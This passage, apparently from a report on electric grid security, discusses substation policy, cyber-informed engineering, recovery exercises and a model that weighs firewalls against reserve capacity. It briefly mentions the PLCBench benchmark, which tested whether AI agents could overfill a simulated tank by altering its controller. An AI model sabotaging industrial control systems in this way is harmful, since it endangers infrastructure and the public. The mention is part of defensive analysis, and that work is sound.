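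NERC's framework is also meant to reduce the number of critical substations. When FERC asked whether the physical security rules should cover more sites, NERC answered that the existing standard "appropriately focuses limited industry resources" on critical substations. If a utility adds a second route around such a substation, losing the substation no longer threatens the wider grid, and the site becomes a less attractive target. This works well against gunfire or a bomb at one site, but much less well against a flaw shared by many minor sites. A utility that replaces one big substation with several small ones may also have more low-impact systems to look after.

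### Cyber-informed engineering

Engineers can also design equipment so that no computer command can produce the worst result. In cyber-informed engineering, they identify the outcomes they can't accept and try to make them physically impossible, or at least much less severe. PLCBench tested whether AI agents could overfill a simulated tank by altering its controller. On a real tank, a large enough overflow pipe would prevent that whatever the agent did. A mechanical device can also shut off the steam when a turbine spins too fast, without relying on the turbine's software.

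Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* starts from the view that traditional cybersecurity can't fully deal with the growing risks to energy systems. It is meant to help state energy offices and utility commissions build cyber-informed engineering into planning, grants and the process for connecting new plants. For example, states could give preference in grant programmes to projects that use it. This could be particularly useful for small plants that NERC's mandatory CIP standards don't cover.

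Like protective relays, these safeguards do more to prevent long outages than short ones. To prevent short outages, engineers can limit how much one intruder can switch off. If the manufacturer of the 20 wind farms divided its remote access into five separate systems, each reaching four farms, an intruder in one system could disconnect at most 400 MW instead of 2,000 MW. A 400 MW loss is much more ordinary for a grid to absorb. The planner can enter the smaller figure in the study, so this security measure, unlike a stronger password, changes the result. A flaw common to all five systems could still expose every farm. To prevent this, an owner could require someone on site to turn a physical switch before anyone can change important settings remotely, though staff would then have to drive to the farm for each change.

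Measures like these are cheapest when engineers include them in the original design. Much of the grid's new capacity is still being designed, which is a strong argument for starting with it. Retrofitting old power stations would cost more and often require shutting them down temporarily.

### Practising recovery

Utilities can also shorten the blackouts they fail to prevent. If blackouts are all the same size, restoring everyone in half the time avoids as many customer-hours of lost power as preventing half the blackouts. Utilities can prepare to do this without guessing which sites an attacker would choose, and the same crews, spare transformers and plans are useful after a hurricane.

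NERC's main rehearsal is GridEx, which its information-sharing centre has run every two years since 2011. Utilities and government agencies respond to a simulated campaign of cyber and physical attacks, mostly from their own workplaces, while senior executives and officials work through a separate scenario. Participants learn whom they would need to call, which decisions nobody has clear authority to make, and what happens to their plans when the telephones fail. Engineers in Spain had to deal with telephone failures when they restarted the grid in 2025.

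GridEx exercises don't cut power to real customers, so they can't measure how long recovery would take. Starting in 2018, the US defence research agency DARPA came closer by having utility crews restart a small isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of hackers interfered. Such exercises are expensive, and a small grid is much easier to restart than a regional one.

Buchanan reported that NERC also plans guidance on how several companies should respond together to a large cyber incident. This guidance would help most when an attack hits neighbouring utilities that would normally lend each other crews. But faster recovery does little for people who can't go without power for even an hour, and it is a poor substitute for preventing a collapse that would take days to reverse.

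### Weighing security against reserve capacity

Utilities will probably need some mixture of these remedies. In *Electric power system security*, Karangelos and Wehenkel (2025) model the choice of mixture as a sequence of three decisions. A planner decides which substations get updated firewall rules and how much reserve generating capacity to buy. An attacker sees those choices and picks the most damaging response. The grid operator then limits the damage as cheaply as possible. The planner tries to minimize the sum of upfront spending and the expected cost of an attack.

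In Karangelos and Wehenkel's model, the chance of an attack is 1%, and the attacker can break into at most two substations. They compared an attacker whom updated firewalls always stop with one who can always get past them, and also tested an even chance of facing either. The table gives their results for a standard test network of 24 nodes, with costs as percentages of the normal cost of generation.

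| Firewall updates the planner can make | Attackers who can get past them | Substations updated | Extra spending on generation and reserves | Expected cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | 22 | 0% | 0% |
| Unlimited | Half | 21 | 7.2% | 49.9% |
| Unlimited | All | 0 | 17.2% | 83.4% |
| Up to three | None | 3 | 17.5% | 54.9% |
| Up to three | Half | 3 | 17.7% | 69.1% |
| Up to three | All | 0 | 17.2% | 83.4% |

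If firewalls always worked and staff could update any number of them, the planner would rely on security alone, at an extra cost of 0.29%. This is the strongest case for security being cheaper than a stronger grid, but it fails once half the attackers can get past the firewalls, because the planner then buys reserves as well.

The argument also fails if staff can update only three sites. The planner then spends 17.5% more on generation and reserves, even though the firewalls never fail, because the attacker can target a site without the update. A utility with one computer specialist and dozens of substations is in a similar position.

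On a larger test network of 118 nodes, the best three sites to protect changed when the planner allowed for attackers who could get past the firewalls. A company's security team might therefore protect the wrong sites if it didn't know what reserves the planners were buying. Karangelos and Wehenkel conclude that the two kinds of protection complement each other and neither can replace the other.

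Their percentages depend heavily on their assumptions. They priced lost supply at hundreds of times the average cost of generating it, and a firewall update at about 0.01% of the cost of an hour's generation. Their simplified power flow model leaves out voltage, so it could not reproduce a collapse like the one in Spain and Portugal. They considered reserves but not new lines, which take longer to build and last for decades.

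The method is more useful than the numbers because it requires planners to write down what share of attackers can probably get past the company's security, and to revise the plan when that share changes. If AI agents raise the share, the best choice moves down the table, from relying on firewalls towards paying for more reserves. Reserves suit a threat that may change much faster than anyone can build a transmission line, because an operator can buy extra for a month of high tension and then stop.
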